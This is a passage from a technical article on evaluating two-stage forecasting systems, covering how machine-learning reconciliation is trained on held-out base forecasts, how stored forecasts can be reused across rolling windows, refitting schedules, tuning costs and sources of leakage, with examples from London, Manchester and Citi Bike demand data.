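| Equal numbers of both | 0.79 | 11.3 | 31.2 |

These errors exclude the unpredictable part of demand, which is the same in every cell. Training on mixed lead times increases the error slightly at the shortest and longest lead times, but training on one lead time and forecasting at another increases it more. The London test week contains the same lead times in the same proportions as the validation weeks, so the forest's compromise between lead times at least suits the task.

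An evaluator could add the lead time as a column, or train a separate forest for each day of the horizon. Separate forests would each have 136 rows for 138 inputs. In London, adding a column would not show whether the corrections differ because of lead time or day of the week, since each lead time always falls on the same weekday. The issue does not arise for the base model that repeats last week's value, because all its forecasts use data exactly a week old.

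The Citi Bike design uses one-day inner windows, so every training row lies within a day after its origin. The table has 1,344 rows, but building it from scratch takes 28 rounds of base fits, compared with four for London.

Spiliotis, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning*, developed the method that Rombouts and colleagues extend, but they built the training data differently. Their inner windows move one period at a time, and their learner trains only on one-step-ahead forecasts. They then apply it to every step of the horizon, up to 12 months ahead for Australian tourism and eight weeks ahead for sales of breakfast products. This is the case in the first row of the table above, where the learner leaves long-range forecasts too close to their original values.

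Spiliotis and colleagues chose one-step forecasts because longer ones leave fewer training rows. At the first outer origin, the tourism data give 108 one-step rows. Training the learner only on forecasts 12 months ahead would leave 97, a small loss. The argument for one-step rows is stronger for the sales data, which give only 26 one-step rows and would give 19 eight-step rows. Spiliotis and colleagues limit the argument to short series and to data such as monthly or quarterly records. They say the method extends easily to longer steps, which would better simulate the real task.

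The second stage still reduced error despite the mismatch. At the most detailed level, the random forest cut the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of the base forecasts from 0.857 to 0.812 for tourism and from 0.540 to 0.465 for sales. MASE divides a forecast's average absolute error by that of a simple seasonal forecast on past data. Neither this study nor that of Rombouts and colleagues compares the two kinds of training rows on the same data, so how much the mismatch reduces accuracy in practice is unknown.

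### Learning from 140-day models and correcting 168-day models

The London forests train on forecasts from base models fitted to 140 days, then correct forecasts from models fitted to 168 days, which is 20% more data. Wolpert's original method has the same mismatch, but its two fits differ by only one observation.

The least-squares formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. For a model with 35 coefficients, the expected error on new outcomes is 1.25σ² after fitting to 140 observations and 1.21σ² after fitting to 168, a difference of about 3%. The SARIMA models for the daily series have at most eight autoregressive and moving-average coefficients, so the same calculation gives a difference of about 1%. The learner therefore trains on forecasts slightly worse than those it will correct, and gives them slightly too little weight. Training on fitted values causes a much larger error by giving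 the forecasts too much weight.

A forecaster can avoid the difference in length by making the final fit on the latest 140 days, from day 29 to day 168. This discards the oldest four weeks, which wastes useful data if demand is stable but may improve the forecast if demand has recently changed.

Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, skip the final fit. They use five inner windows and forecast the test period with the models from the last one. In London, the models fitted on days 22 to 161 would forecast days 169 to 175. They could still use the demand of days 162 to 168 as input, but their coefficients would come from data that end a week before the origin. This saves one of six rounds of fitting at a single origin, which is worthwhile if some of the base models are neural networks, as in their study. The drawback is a different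 mismatch, because the forecasts start right after the training data end in each inner window but one horizon later in the test.

### What the second stage gained in London

The benchmarks in the London study are *linear reconciliation* methods, which adjust forecasts for areas, zones and the city so that they add up. Each area also has an indirect forecast, which is its zone's forecast minus the forecasts for the zone's other areas. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, prove that standard unbiased linear reconciliation is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the direct and indirect forecasts for each area. The best weights depend on how the base forecasts' errors vary together, which is normally estimated from in-sample errors.

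The table shows the WAPE of half-hourly area forecasts.

| Base forecasts | No second stage | Best linear method | Random forest | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's value | 0.3576 | – | 0.2762 | 0.2898 | 0.3017 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.3180 | 0.3070 | 0.2809 | 0.2960 | 0.3161 |
| SARIMA | 0.3118 | 0.3013 | 0.2801 | 0.2933 | 0.3195 |
| Average of the three | 0.2950 | 0.2909 | 0.2758 | 0.2900 | 0.3026 |

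LightGBM, like XGBoost, builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The first row has no linear result because last week's values already add up, so the linear methods have nothing to adjust.

With SARIMA, the best linear method reduced the error by about 3% and the random forest by about 10%. Rombouts and colleagues attribute the advantage of machine learning to its flexibility and to being trained directly to reduce forecast error. But the methods also use different training data. The linear methods estimate their weights from the base models' residuals on data those models were fitted to, while the forests learn from held-out forecasts up to a week ahead. Spiliotis and colleagues similarly criticize earlier linear methods for using one-step in-sample errors, which may not represent accuracy on new data. Training a linear method on the validation weeks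 would show how much of the forest's gain comes from the inner windows, but neither study does this.

The second-stage learner can still overfit its training table even when it is built from held-out forecasts. With default settings, XGBoost did worse than SARIMA alone. It had only 952 rows to learn from, and its default learning rate of 0.3 lets each new tree make a large correction. Tuning its settings on the validation weeks reduced its error to 0.2790, about the same as the forest's.

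In the first column, averaging the three base models without a second stage gives 0.2950, which beats every XGBoost result in the table. The forest improves this to 0.2758. With the forest, the choice of base model hardly matters, and last week's value, which takes no time to fit, does as well as SARIMA. Rombouts and colleagues conclude that a firm need not search widely for better base models.

These gains are for small areas and short periods. For daily demand in the whole city, SARIMA's error rose from 0.0526 without a second stage to 0.0586 with the forests. Each forest minimizes the error for its own area, and nothing in its training penalizes errors that many areas share. Such errors add up in the city total, while errors specific to one area tend to cancel out.

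The training objective also differs from the score. The forests minimize squared error, which leads to forecasts of the mean, while WAPE is lowest for forecasts of the median. If a quiet slot has no deliveries 60% of the time and two deliveries otherwise, the mean is 0.8 and the median is 0. Forecasting 0.8 gives an average absolute error of 0.96, and forecasting 0 gives 0.8. Spiliotis and colleagues suggest this as one reason their learners did better on squared-error measures than on absolute ones. Rombouts and colleagues tried another objective designed for data with many zeros, but it did not improve their results.

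### What recent validation weeks were worth in Manchester

The collapse in demand at Bolton Central on 14 June 2023 shows how the two stages adapt at different speeds. The table shows how many days since the collapse are in each stage's data.

| Outer origin | Days since 14 June in the learner's 28 validation days | Days since 14 June in the final fit's 168 days |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 5 (18%) | 5 (3%) |
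| 25 June | 12 (43%) | 12 (7%) |
| 2 July | 19 (68%) | 19 (11%) |
| 9 July | 26 (93%) | 26 (15%) |
| 16 July | 28 (100%) | 33 (20%) |
| 17 September | 28 (100%) | 96 (57%) |

Rombouts and colleagues report WAPEs for the periods before 14 June, from 14 June to 14 July, and after 14 July. They average the errors of half-hourly forecasts, with SARIMA as the base model, over Manchester's 24 areas. The linear method is the one that did best in London.

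| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA alone | 0.3549 | 0.8124 | 0.7166 |
| Linear method | 0.3435 | 0.7986 | 0.7023 |
| Random forest | 0.3226 | 0.8004 | 0.4206 |
| LightGBM | 0.3418 | 0.7516 | 0.4386 |

During the shift, the forest barely improved on SARIMA. At the first origins, most of its training rows still paired the old forecasts with the old level of demand. Once all the validation weeks came after the collapse, the forest's error was about 40% lower than SARIMA's. That error, 0.42, was still nearly a third above its earlier 0.32.

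The linear method stayed close to SARIMA throughout. Its residuals come from the whole 168-day fit, so they adjust slowly. Li and colleagues explain that the standard theory of unbiased linear reconciliation also assumes that base forecasts are right on average, but after the collapse SARIMA's forecasts for some areas were far too high. A forest can change a forecast from 30 to 2 if the recent rows support it. Its advantage therefore comes partly from its recent training data and partly from its freedom to make large corrections, and the study does not separate the two.

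The WAPE also exaggerates the gain, because it can be very large for an area with almost no deliveries left. A single area with a WAPE of about 9 is enough to raise the average of 24 areas from 0.35 to 0.72. Measured by MASE, the forest improved on SARIMA by 17% after the shift. Most of the 40% gain therefore probably comes from a few areas where demand collapsed, and a firm that cares mainly about its busy areas would gain less.

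### How many validation windows

More inner windows give the learner more rows, but the additional rows are older. In London, one validation week would give 238 rows for 138 inputs, four give 952 and eight would give 1,904. In Manchester, eight validation weeks would not all have fallen after the collapse until the origin of 13 August, four weeks later than with four. If N stays at 168 days, using eight weeks also shortens each estimation set from 140 days to 112. Rombouts and colleagues use four weeks and do not test other numbers.

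Bosch and colleagues test the number of windows as part of a comparison of 33 ways to combine forecasts. They apply 11 base models, from exponential smoothing to neural networks and a pretrained model, to 50 datasets with about 90,000 series. The last H observations of each series are the test set, and the five preceding blocks of H observations are the validation sets. The table shows the average error of the best method of each type, relative to the median of the 11 base forecasts. One column is for *quantile forecasts*, which give nine points in the range of likely outcomes, and the other is for forecasts of a single number.

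| Combination method | Quantile forecasts | Single-number forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the base forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The one model with the best validation score | 1.001 | 1.026 |
| Average weighted by validation accuracy | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Greedy ensemble | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| Linear learner | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Nonlinear learner | 1.011 | 1.033 |

A greedy ensemble starts empty and repeatedly adds whichever base model lowers the validation error most, so a model added three times gets three times the weight of a model added once. This method and the linear learner cut the error by about 5% for quantile forecasts and 2.5% for single-number forecasts. Earlier research had often found that simple averages did as well as more elaborate methods. Bosch and colleagues attribute the difference from those earlier findings partly to larger datasets and more modern base models.

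The comparison used test results to choose the best method of each type, which favors types with many versions, and it included 18 linear learners but only four nonlinear ones. It also used only one test window per dataset and one random seed.

Trees did badly on the 50 datasets but well in London, perhaps because the learners' tasks differ. On the 50 datasets, the learner combines 11 forecasts of the same quantity, and weighting them is a natural way to do this. The London forests combine forecasts for different areas and time scales, where simple weights are less likely to capture the useful relations.

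Bosch and colleagues then varied the number of validation windows from one to five. The nonlinear learner gained most from additional windows, as one would expect of a method with many adjustable parameters. Choosing the single best model worked best with one window, which they take as a sign that older data are a poorer guide to accuracy in the test period. A forecaster who only wants to pick a model may therefore do best with the latest window alone, while one who trains a flexible learner needs more windows, even though they add older rows.

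### A third layer needs its own window

No single learner was best on all 50 datasets, so Bosch and colleagues train 14 second-stage learners and add a third stage that combines their forecasts with the greedy method.

The third stage needs held-out forecasts for the same reason the second does. A flexible second-stage learner such as XGBoost can closely fit the validation rows it trained on, so a third stage trained on its predictions for those rows would give it too much weight, just as the learner in the least-squares example gave too much weight to model A.

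To prevent this, Bosch and colleagues train the second-stage learners on all the validation windows except the last. They use these learners to forecast the last window, and the third stage trains on the results. With the London windows, the forest, XGBoost and LightGBM would train on the 714 rows from the first three validation weeks and forecast the 238 slots of the fourth. The third stage would choose weights for the three learners from their errors in that week. Finally, the second-stage learners train again on all the validation windows to include the most recent data. Omitting this step cut the training time by a third but raised the relative error from 0.945 to 0.950.

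The three-stage system was the most accurate overall, with relative errors of 0.945 for quantile forecasts and 0.954 for single-number forecasts. It improved on a linear second stage by 0.2% for quantile forecasts and about 2% for single-number forecasts. For quantile forecasts, its median training time, excluding the base models, was 721 seconds, compared with 11 for the linear learner. The third stage helped more when the base models were weaker. After Bosch and colleagues removed the five best base models, the three-stage system scored 0.947 and the linear learner 0.978.

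The system needs at least two validation windows, and with two it beat every other method. Picking the second-stage learner that did best in the last window was less accurate than combining the learners, with a relative error of 0.973 for quantile forecasts. The three-stage system tended to do poorly on 11 of the 50 datasets, where the second-stage learners differed widely in accuracy. Bosch and colleagues suspect that one window was too little data for the third stage in these cases. Giving the third stage a second window would leave the second-stage learners only three of the five windows to train on before the final refit, unless the forecaster also fits the base models to additional, older windows.

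## Reusing base forecasts from one outer step to the next

Each outer step of the London evaluation needs five fits of every base model to every series, one for each of the four inner windows and one final fit. Most of the inner fits repeat work from the previous step. The table shows what changes when the outer origin moves from day 168 to day 175.

| | Outer origin at day 168 | Outer origin at day 175 |
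|---|---|---|
| Inner window 1 | fit 1–140, forecast 141–147 | fit 8–147, forecast 148–154 |
| Inner window 2 | fit 8–147, forecast 148–154 | fit 15–154, forecast 155–161 |
| Inner window 3 | fit 15–154, forecast 155–161 | fit 22–161, forecast 162–168 |
| Inner window 4 | fit 22–161, forecast 162–168 | fit 29–168, forecast 169–175 |
| Final fit | fit 1–168, forecast 169–175 | fit 8–175, forecast 176–182 |

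The first three inner windows at day 175 are the same as the last three at day 168, so Rombouts and colleagues reuse the base forecasts for those three validation weeks. Only two fits are new, one on days 29–168 to forecast the latest validation week and the final one on days 8–175.

The same overlap occurs at every step. At outer origin k, the estimation set of inner window j ends on day 140 + 7(k + j − 2). This day depends only on k + j, so window 4 at one origin becomes window 3 at the next, then window 2, then window 1, and then drops out.

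### How many fits reuse saves

With R inner windows and K outer windows, the number of fits per series and base model is:

- K(R + 1) if the evaluator computes everything afresh
- R + 2K − 1 if the evaluator reuses the inner forecasts
- R + K if the evaluator can reuse the final forecasts too

The second formula counts R + 1 fits at the first origin and two at each later one. The third applies when the inner and final models have estimation sets of the same length. In London, the final fit at day 168 would then use the latest 140 days (days 29–168). Inner window 4 at day 175 has the same estimation set, so the test forecast from day 168 serves as that window's validation forecast, and each later origin needs only one fit.

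| | London | Citi Bike |
|---|---|---|
| Outer windows, K | 31 | 197 |
| Inner windows, R | 4 | 28 |
| Fits without reuse | 155 | 5,713 |
| Fits when reusing inner forecasts | 65 | 421 |
| Fits when reusing inner and final forecasts | 35 | 225 |

These counts are calculated from the published design, since Rombouts and colleagues do not report how many models they fitted. The counts cover only SARIMA and exponential smoothing, because repeating last week's value requires no fitting.

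Reusing the inner forecasts cuts the number of SARIMA fits across London's 408 series from 63,240 to 26,520. For the 70 Citi Bike series (six areas and the whole city, each at ten time scales), the number falls from 399,910 to 29,470. In a long evaluation with R inner windows, the number of fits with reuse approaches 2/(R + 1) of the number without it, which is 40% for four inner windows and 7% for 28. The Citi Bike design, with its one-day inner windows, needs more fits per series than London's at the first outer step, but after that both need two new fits per series at each step.

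Reducing the fits from 65 to 35 could also change the accuracy, because the final fit loses four weeks of data. The evaluator could instead lengthen the inner estimation sets to 168 days, but N would then be 196 and the record would hold only 27 outer windows.

Reuse also reduces the computation needed to experiment with the second stage. By the outer origin of day 196, the store holds eight validation weeks, from day 141 onwards. An evaluator could compare forests trained on four weeks and on eight at the last 27 origins without fitting any more base models. They could also test a different learner, a different loss function or a smaller set of input columns in the same way. Testing a new setting for a base model requires another 65 fits for every series.

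### When a stored forecast is identical to a new one

A stored forecast matches a recomputed one if both use the same data and the same calculation. The dates are the easiest part to check. The estimation set must depend only on the forecast's origin, not on the outer step that uses the forecast.

| Inner windows | Outer window | Estimation set for the week of days 148–154, at outer origin 168 | The same, at outer origin 175 | Fits in London |
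|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | Rolling | 8–147 | 8–147 | 65 |
| Rolling | Expanding | 8–147 | 8–147 | 65 |
| Expanding | Expanding | 1–147 | 1–147 | 35 |
| Expanding | Rolling | 1–147 | 8–147 | 155 |

In the last row, the outer window drops days 1 to 7 when it moves. Every inner estimation set starts where the outer window starts, so all four inner windows change and the evaluator has to refit everything.

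Expanding inner and outer windows require the fewest model fits without changing the final fit. Every model, inner or final, uses all the data from day 1 to its origin. The final fit at the day-168 outer origin is therefore also the last inner fit at the day-175 outer origin, even though the inner and final estimation sets at any one outer origin differ in length.

Reuse also requires the inner and outer steps to line up. London's inner origins are seven days apart and span 21 days, so an inner window recurs only if the outer origin has moved by 7, 14 or 21 days. With an outer step of 14 days, two of the four windows could be reused. With an outer step of one day, no windows could be reused from the previous step, but some could be reused from the step seven days earlier, which would reduce the total from 1,055 fits to 443. With an outer step of five days, no window would recur, because the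 origin moves by 5, 10, 15 and 20 days and then by more than 21.

The settings must also be the same, including those the software chooses. The SARIMA procedure in the London study searches for the best number of terms each time it runs. The search gives the same answer on the same data, so reuse is exact, but only while the search limits and software version stay the same.

The third condition is that the data have not changed. If the firm corrects its demand figures for January, a refit will give slightly different forecasts from the stored ones. A *global model* is trained on many series at once, so adding a new delivery area would change the forecasts for every existing area. Rombouts and colleagues fit SARIMA and exponential smoothing to each series separately, so adding an area does not affect those forecasts.

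The last condition concerns models with a random element, such as neural networks with random starting weights. The evaluator has to fix the random seed to get the same forecasts from a second run. Reuse is still valid if the seed differs, because the stored forecasts are as good a sample of the method's output as new ones would be. However, the results will not exactly match a full recomputation, so an error in the reuse code is harder to detect. With a model that has no random element, the evaluator can check the code by recomputing a few stored forecasts from scratch, including some from late in the evaluation, and checking that they match exactly.

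### What to record with each forecast

Storing the base forecasts is easier than retrieving the right ones, because they take up little space. For a week in London, each of the 136 places has 238 half-hourly forecasts, 119 hourly ones and seven daily ones, so all 65 rounds of fits produce about 3.2 million numbers per base model.

| Label | Example | Mistake that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Romford, half-hourly | Using an hourly forecast as a half-hourly one |
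| Model, settings and software version | SARIMA, with the limits of its search | Mixing forecasts from before and after a change |
| First and last day of the estimation set | 29 and 168 | Confusing inner and final forecasts |
| Forecast origin | End of day 168 | Using a forecast at an outer origin before it existed |
| Target period | 20 February 2023, 12:30 | Pairing a forecast with the wrong outcome |
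| Data version | Date of the extract | Mixing forecasts made from original and corrected data |
| Random seed | 1 | Being unable to reproduce a forecast |
| Processing | Rounded, negatives set to zero | Rounding some training rows and not others |

The estimation dates matter because the store holds two SARIMA forecasts for each slot of days 169–175, both with their origin at day 168. One comes from the final fit on days 1–168, and the evaluator used it for scoring. The other comes from inner window 4 at the next outer step, which uses days 29–168. A program that looks up forecasts by series, origin and target period could return either. If it returned the scored forecast, the learner would train on a mixture of forecasts from 140-day and 168-day models. This would probably affect accuracy only slightly, but the results would not match the design that the evaluator reports.

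The origin needs its own label because it can differ from the end of the estimation set, as in Bosch and colleagues' system, which skips the final fit.

In software, the two stages are often separate. *Forecast Reconciliation in R* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) presents FoRecoML, a package that includes the random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM methods of the London study. Its functions take base forecasts as their main input and return forecasts that add up. An analyst can therefore produce the base forecasts once, with any software, and run several learners on them, but has to make sure that each forecast comes from the right window.

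### Why an old test week can become training data

Days 169–175 are the test week at the first outer origin and a validation week at the next four. This is allowed because the rule that a test set is for scoring only applies to one outer origin at a time. The forest that forecast days 169–175 was trained on days 141–168, and the evaluator has already stored its forecasts. The forest trained on days 169–175 forecasts days 176–182. On the evening of day 175, Stuart would know the past week's demand and would have good reason to use it.

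Thirty of London's 31 test weeks later become validation weeks and also enter the estimation sets of later base models. This would happen without reuse too, because a full recomputation uses the same outcomes. Exact reuse only avoids repeating a calculation, so it cannot make a valid score invalid. But if a forecast used later information when it was first made, reuse does not correct it and copies it into several training tables.

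One way to misuse old test weeks is to collect all the stored validation forecasts into a single table, train one forest on it and score the forest on the same 31 weeks. The forest would then be forecasting outcomes it had trained on. To prevent this, the program should select training rows by date at each outer origin and accept only rows whose outcomes the firm already had.

This check is more demanding when the outer step is shorter than the horizon. A forecast issued on day 168 covers days 169–175, but if the London origin moved by one day, the firm would know only the first of the seven outcomes on day 169. The remaining rows would become available one by one over the following six days. The check must also allow for delays in the data. If Stuart needed two days to settle its demand figures, the learner could not train on the last two days before the origin.

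A subtler mistake is to take the rows for an old test week from the wrong model. The final fit at day 175 is estimated on data that includes days 169–175, so it produces fitted values for those days. These would be easy to store in place of the real forecasts, but they have all the problems of fitted values described in the previous section.

The evaluator's own decisions can also bias the score. After seeing the errors for all 31 weeks, an evaluator might drop the worst base model and report the remaining system's score over the same 31 weeks. Stored forecasts make this tempting because the new score takes only minutes to compute. If the decision is based on only the first 20 test weeks, the last 11 can test it fairly, but the new system's score on the first 20 is likely to be too good.

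Neighbouring outer windows share three of their four validation weeks whether or not base forecasts are reused. This overlap contributes to the dependence between their errors, which a significance test has to allow for.

### Tuning every fourth step

Once the base forecasts are stored, the learner can take more computing time than any other part of the evaluation if the evaluator tunes it. Rombouts and colleagues report approximate times on an ordinary 2.4 GHz computer for one fit with default settings and for one round of tuning. The errors are for half-hourly area forecasts in London, with SARIMA as the base model.

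| | Time, default settings | Time, one tuning round | Error, default | Error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 7 seconds | 400 seconds | 0.2801 | 0.2784 |
| XGBoost | 1 second | 600 seconds | 0.3195 | 0.2790 |
| LightGBM | 1 second | 900 seconds | 0.2933 | 0.2801 |

A round of tuning tries many combinations of settings. For each combination, the procedure leaves out each of the four validation weeks in turn, trains on the other three and measures the error on the week it left out. For the forest, the settings are the number of trees, the number of columns tried at each split and the minimum leaf size.

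To reduce computation, Rombouts and colleagues tune at every fourth outer step (1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29, or 8 of the 31) and keep the settings fixed in between. Step 1 uses days 141–168 for validation and step 5 uses days 169–196, so each tuning round validates on four weeks that no earlier round has used.

If the reported times are for a single area, as the description of "one ML fit" suggests, fitting the 3,627 forests with default settings one after another takes about 7 hours. Tuning the forest for each of the 117 areas adds 104 hours when done at every fourth step, whereas tuning at every step would add 403 hours. These totals are calculated from the reported times, and running several areas in parallel would shorten them.

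Settings from one outer step can be reused at later steps but not at earlier ones. The settings from step 5 depend on demand up to day 196, so the evaluator may use them at steps 6, 7 and 8. Using them at step 4, whose test week is days 190–196, would be leakage.

For the random forest, 104 hours of tuning reduced the error by 0.6%, so Rombouts and colleagues prefer the forest with default settings. XGBoost needs tuning to be competitive. Tuning made forecasts of daily citywide demand worse with all three learners, raising the forest's error from 0.0586 to 0.0621 and LightGBM's from 0.0538 to 0.0589. Tuning, like training, uses only each area's own error. On the Citi Bike data, tuning did not improve the forest or LightGBM overall, and improved XGBoost by less than 2%.

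### Refitting base models less often

An evaluator can also save time by keeping a fitted model for several steps. Unlike exact reuse, this changes the forecasts, so the evaluator needs to know by how much.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested this on two retail datasets: daily sales of 28,298 products in Walmart shops, from the M5 forecasting competition, and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. Zanotti trained ten global models, five of them neural networks, although two were too slow to run on the daily data. The forecast origin moved through the last year of each dataset one period at a time, with an expanding estimation set and a horizon of 28 days or 13 weeks. Zanotti compared refitting schedules that ranged from weekly to never.

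On the daily data, accuracy hardly depended on the interval between refits. LightGBM had the same error to three decimals whether Zanotti refitted it every week or trained it once for the whole year. Its computing time over the test year fell from 44,428 seconds with weekly refits to 13,245 with a refit every 30 days and 4,256 with none. Neural networks saved less time. The simplest one, a multilayer perceptron, went from 17,583 seconds to 12,219 and then 10,639. These times include making the forecasts, which takes equally long however old the model is, and this probably explains why they did not fall further.

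Forecasts of a range of outcomes were more sensitive to less frequent refitting. On the daily data, the error of the predicted quantiles rose by up to 5 or 6% without refitting, and Zanotti suggests refitting about once a month if quantiles matter. For a retailer the size of Walmart, at cloud prices of $3.50 an hour, the average estimated cost of a year's daily forecasts fell from about $755,000 with weekly refits to $380,000 with monthly ones.

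On the weekly data, several neural networks were more accurate when refitted less often. The perceptron's error fell from 1.554 with weekly refits to 1.472 with refits every four weeks. Other models were too inaccurate to show much about the effect of refitting. Linear regression, for example, had an error of about 7.5, nearly five times the perceptron's.

The London base models are local (each series has its own model), and the evidence for local models is less reassuring. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, repeats the experiment with an additional dataset and two local methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, the family that includes SARIMA. The added dataset has 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition, covering finance, industry and other fields. The errors below are root mean squared errors, scaled by those of a simple forecast on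 past data. The last two columns show how much the forecast for a given day changes on average when the origin moves forward by one day.

| Data and model | Error, refit every 7 days | Error, every 30 days | Error, never | Revision, every 7 days | Revision, never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5, LightGBM (global) | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| M5, exponential smoothing (local) | 0.747 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.104 | 0.000 |
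| M4, linear regression (global) | 1.578 | 1.578 | 1.584 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| M4, exponential smoothing (local) | 1.606 | 2.035 | 5.449 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| M4, ARIMA (local) | 1.621 | 2.056 | 5.674 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

On the M4 series, refitting the local models every 30 days instead of every 7 raised their errors by 27%, and never refitting them more than tripled the errors. Zanotti concludes that global models are more robust because they learn patterns shared by many series.

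The revision columns suggest another explanation. A local model that was never refitted never changed its forecasts during the year, so it cannot have received any of the new data. It issued a single forecast for the whole year from the first origin. The global linear regression kept revising its forecasts at the same rate, so it was still using recent values as inputs. The comparison therefore mixes the age of a model's coefficients with the age of its input data. The age of the data probably matters far more on the M4 series, many of which drift over time. Spiliotis and Petropoulos, whose 2024 study Zanotti set out to extend, found that updating exponential smoothing models less often did not harm their accuracy.

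For London, an evaluator could therefore keep SARIMA's coefficients for a few weeks, as long as the model receives the latest demand at every origin, although nobody has tested this on the London data. Refitting the base models at every fourth origin, on fixed dates, would reduce the fits per series from 65 to 17, with nine for the inner windows and eight for the final forecasts.

Reuse depends on the fixed dates. Suppose the evaluator instead fitted one inner model at each outer step and used it for all four validation weeks. At day 168, a model fitted on days 1–140 would forecast days 148–154, but at day 175, a model fitted on days 8–147 would forecast them. No forecasts could be reused, and the total would be 62 fits, almost the same as with weekly refitting and full reuse.

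With fixed refitting dates, any four consecutive weekly origins include one with a new model and three with models that are one, two and three weeks old. The learner trains on all four ages but corrects a forecast from a model of only one age. If older coefficients make the forecasts worse, the learner will rely slightly too much on a three-week-old model and slightly too little on a new one. Training on forecasts made one to seven days ahead involves the same kind of compromise.

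Zanotti's *The cost of ensembling* shows how computing time grows with the number of models combined. Zanotti averaged the forecasts of the two to five most accurate global models, or of the two to five fastest. On the M5 data, XGBoost alone had an error of 0.739 and took 15,417 seconds. The average of the two most accurate models had an error of 0.741 and took 59,846 seconds, although it forecast the range of outcomes slightly better. Refitting every two weeks instead of every week cut the combinations' computing time by about a third. With no refitting during the year, the combinations of fast models lost less than 2% in accuracy on the M5 data and less than 3% on the weekly data.

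These combinations are simple averages, so they need no inner windows. In a two-stage system with London's design, each additional base model requires 65 more fits per series. Refitting less often therefore saves more fits, but a bad schedule would also affect more forecasts.

Zanotti cautions that the results assume stable data. The retail series had no large, lasting changes during the test year, but this assumption may fail in other applications, as it does for Bolton Central. Zanotti suggests monitoring the forecast errors and refitting when they exceed a threshold, but did not test this. Zanotti also worked out the best interval for each product, typically three to four weeks for the daily data. These intervals were chosen using the test results, so a retailer who adopted them should expect a smaller benefit than the test showed.

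### Keeping the second-stage learner

The evaluator can also keep the fitted learner for several steps. Rombouts and colleagues retrain every learner at every outer step, and suggest studying methods that update a learner gradually as new data arrive. If they retrained the forests only every fourth step, they would train 936 forests instead of 3,627, in under two hours instead of seven.

Manchester illustrates the risk of retraining the forests infrequently. On the schedule that Rombouts and colleagues use for tuning, the forests would be retrained on 11 June and 9 July. Demand in Bolton Central collapsed on 14 June. The forest from 11 June would have no training rows from after the collapse, but it would still correct the forecasts issued on 18 June, 25 June and 2 July. With weekly retraining, recent rows would make up about two-thirds of the training table by 2 July. The learner adapts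 faster than the other parts of the system and takes little compute to retrain with default settings, so it is better to save compute on the base models and the tuning.

### Reading the series once

Neural networks allow another kind of reuse. Many have an *encoder*, which condenses the past of a series into a set of numbers, and a *decoder*, which turns these numbers into forecasts. An ordinary evaluation runs the encoder separately for each origin. For one Citi Bike series, this means processing 168 days at each of 197 origins, a total of 33,096 days.

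If the encoder's output at each day depends only on the days up to then, one pass over 364 days gives the output for every origin. The decoder then makes a forecast from each of these outputs. Forecasters call this method *forking sequences*, because a separate forecast branches off from the series at each origin. They also use it in training, so that the network learns from many origins in each pass.

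The saving applies only while the network's weights stay the same. If the evaluator retrains the network at each outer step, the encoder has to process the series again. The weights must also be trained only on data before the first scored origin, because the same weights produce all the forecasts. Scaling must not use future values either. If the program divides the whole series by its average before the pass, every encoder output depends on later demand.

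A single pass also corresponds to an expanding window. By day 300, the encoder has processed all 300 days, whereas in a rolling design it would have processed only days 133–300. The forecasts can therefore differ slightly from those of the rolling design. Exact agreement requires an encoder with a fixed memory of 168 days or fewer.

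## Leakage between the base models and the second-stage learner

Leakage in a two-stage system can distort two scores. The *outer score* measures the final forecasts on the test weeks and is the accuracy that the evaluator reports. The *inner score* measures the learner on validation data, and the evaluator uses it to choose a learner and its settings. If information leaks only within the validation data, the outer score is still valid, but the system tends to be worse than it could have been. If information leaks from beyond the outer origin, the reported accuracy is too high.

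### Using validation outcomes twice

An outcome in a validation week can be used to fit a base model, train the second-stage learner or evaluate that learner, but using it for more than one of these causes problems. If it is used both to fit a base model and to train the learner, the learner trains on that model's fitted values and gives them too much weight. If it is used both to train and to evaluate the learner, the inner score favors whichever learner fits its training rows most closely.

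It is easier to miss the case in which an outcome fits a base model and judges the learner. Burba and Chen (2021), in *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series*, explain how to avoid it. Their second stage is a neural network that takes separate forecasts for, say, a country, its cities and its shops, and returns forecasts that add up. To choose the network's settings, they divide the training period into ten blocks and do the following for each block:

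1. Set the block aside for validation and keep the other nine for training.
2. Take base models fitted only to the nine training blocks, and use them to forecast all ten.
3. Train the network on the forecasts for the nine blocks and measure its error on the tenth.

If the base models were fitted once on all ten blocks, which would be quicker, their coefficients would depend on the outcomes in the block set aside, and the network's error there would be too low. The least-squares formula gives a rough idea of the size of this bias. A base model with 35 coefficients, fitted to 168 days that include the validation weeks, has an expected squared error of about 0.79σ² on those weeks, compared with 1.25σ² if it is fitted only to the 140 days before them. A learner that passed the forecasts on unchanged would therefore appear to have an error 37% lower than its real one.

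The three steps protect the validation block from leakage, but not the training rows. The network trains on the base models' forecasts for the same nine blocks they were fitted to, so its training inputs are fitted values. The inner score measures the network's performance fairly, but the network is badly trained. Nine of the ten validation blocks also have training data after them. The London design avoids the problem with the training rows because the base model for each validation week uses only earlier data.

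A milder form of double use remains in the London tuning rounds, where the learner is scored on one validation week at a time and trained on the other three. When it is scored on the first week, days 141–147, the estimation sets behind the other three weeks' forecasts all include those days. The learner is also trained on weeks later than the one it is scored on. The effect is probably small, since seven days are a twentieth of each estimation set, and it can only influence the choice of settings. The test week comes after all four validation weeks, so the outer score is unaffected. A stricter evaluator could train the learner on the first three weeks and score it on the fourth, as Bosch and colleagues do when they train their third stage, but the inner score would then depend on a single week.

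### Training on outcomes that do not exist yet

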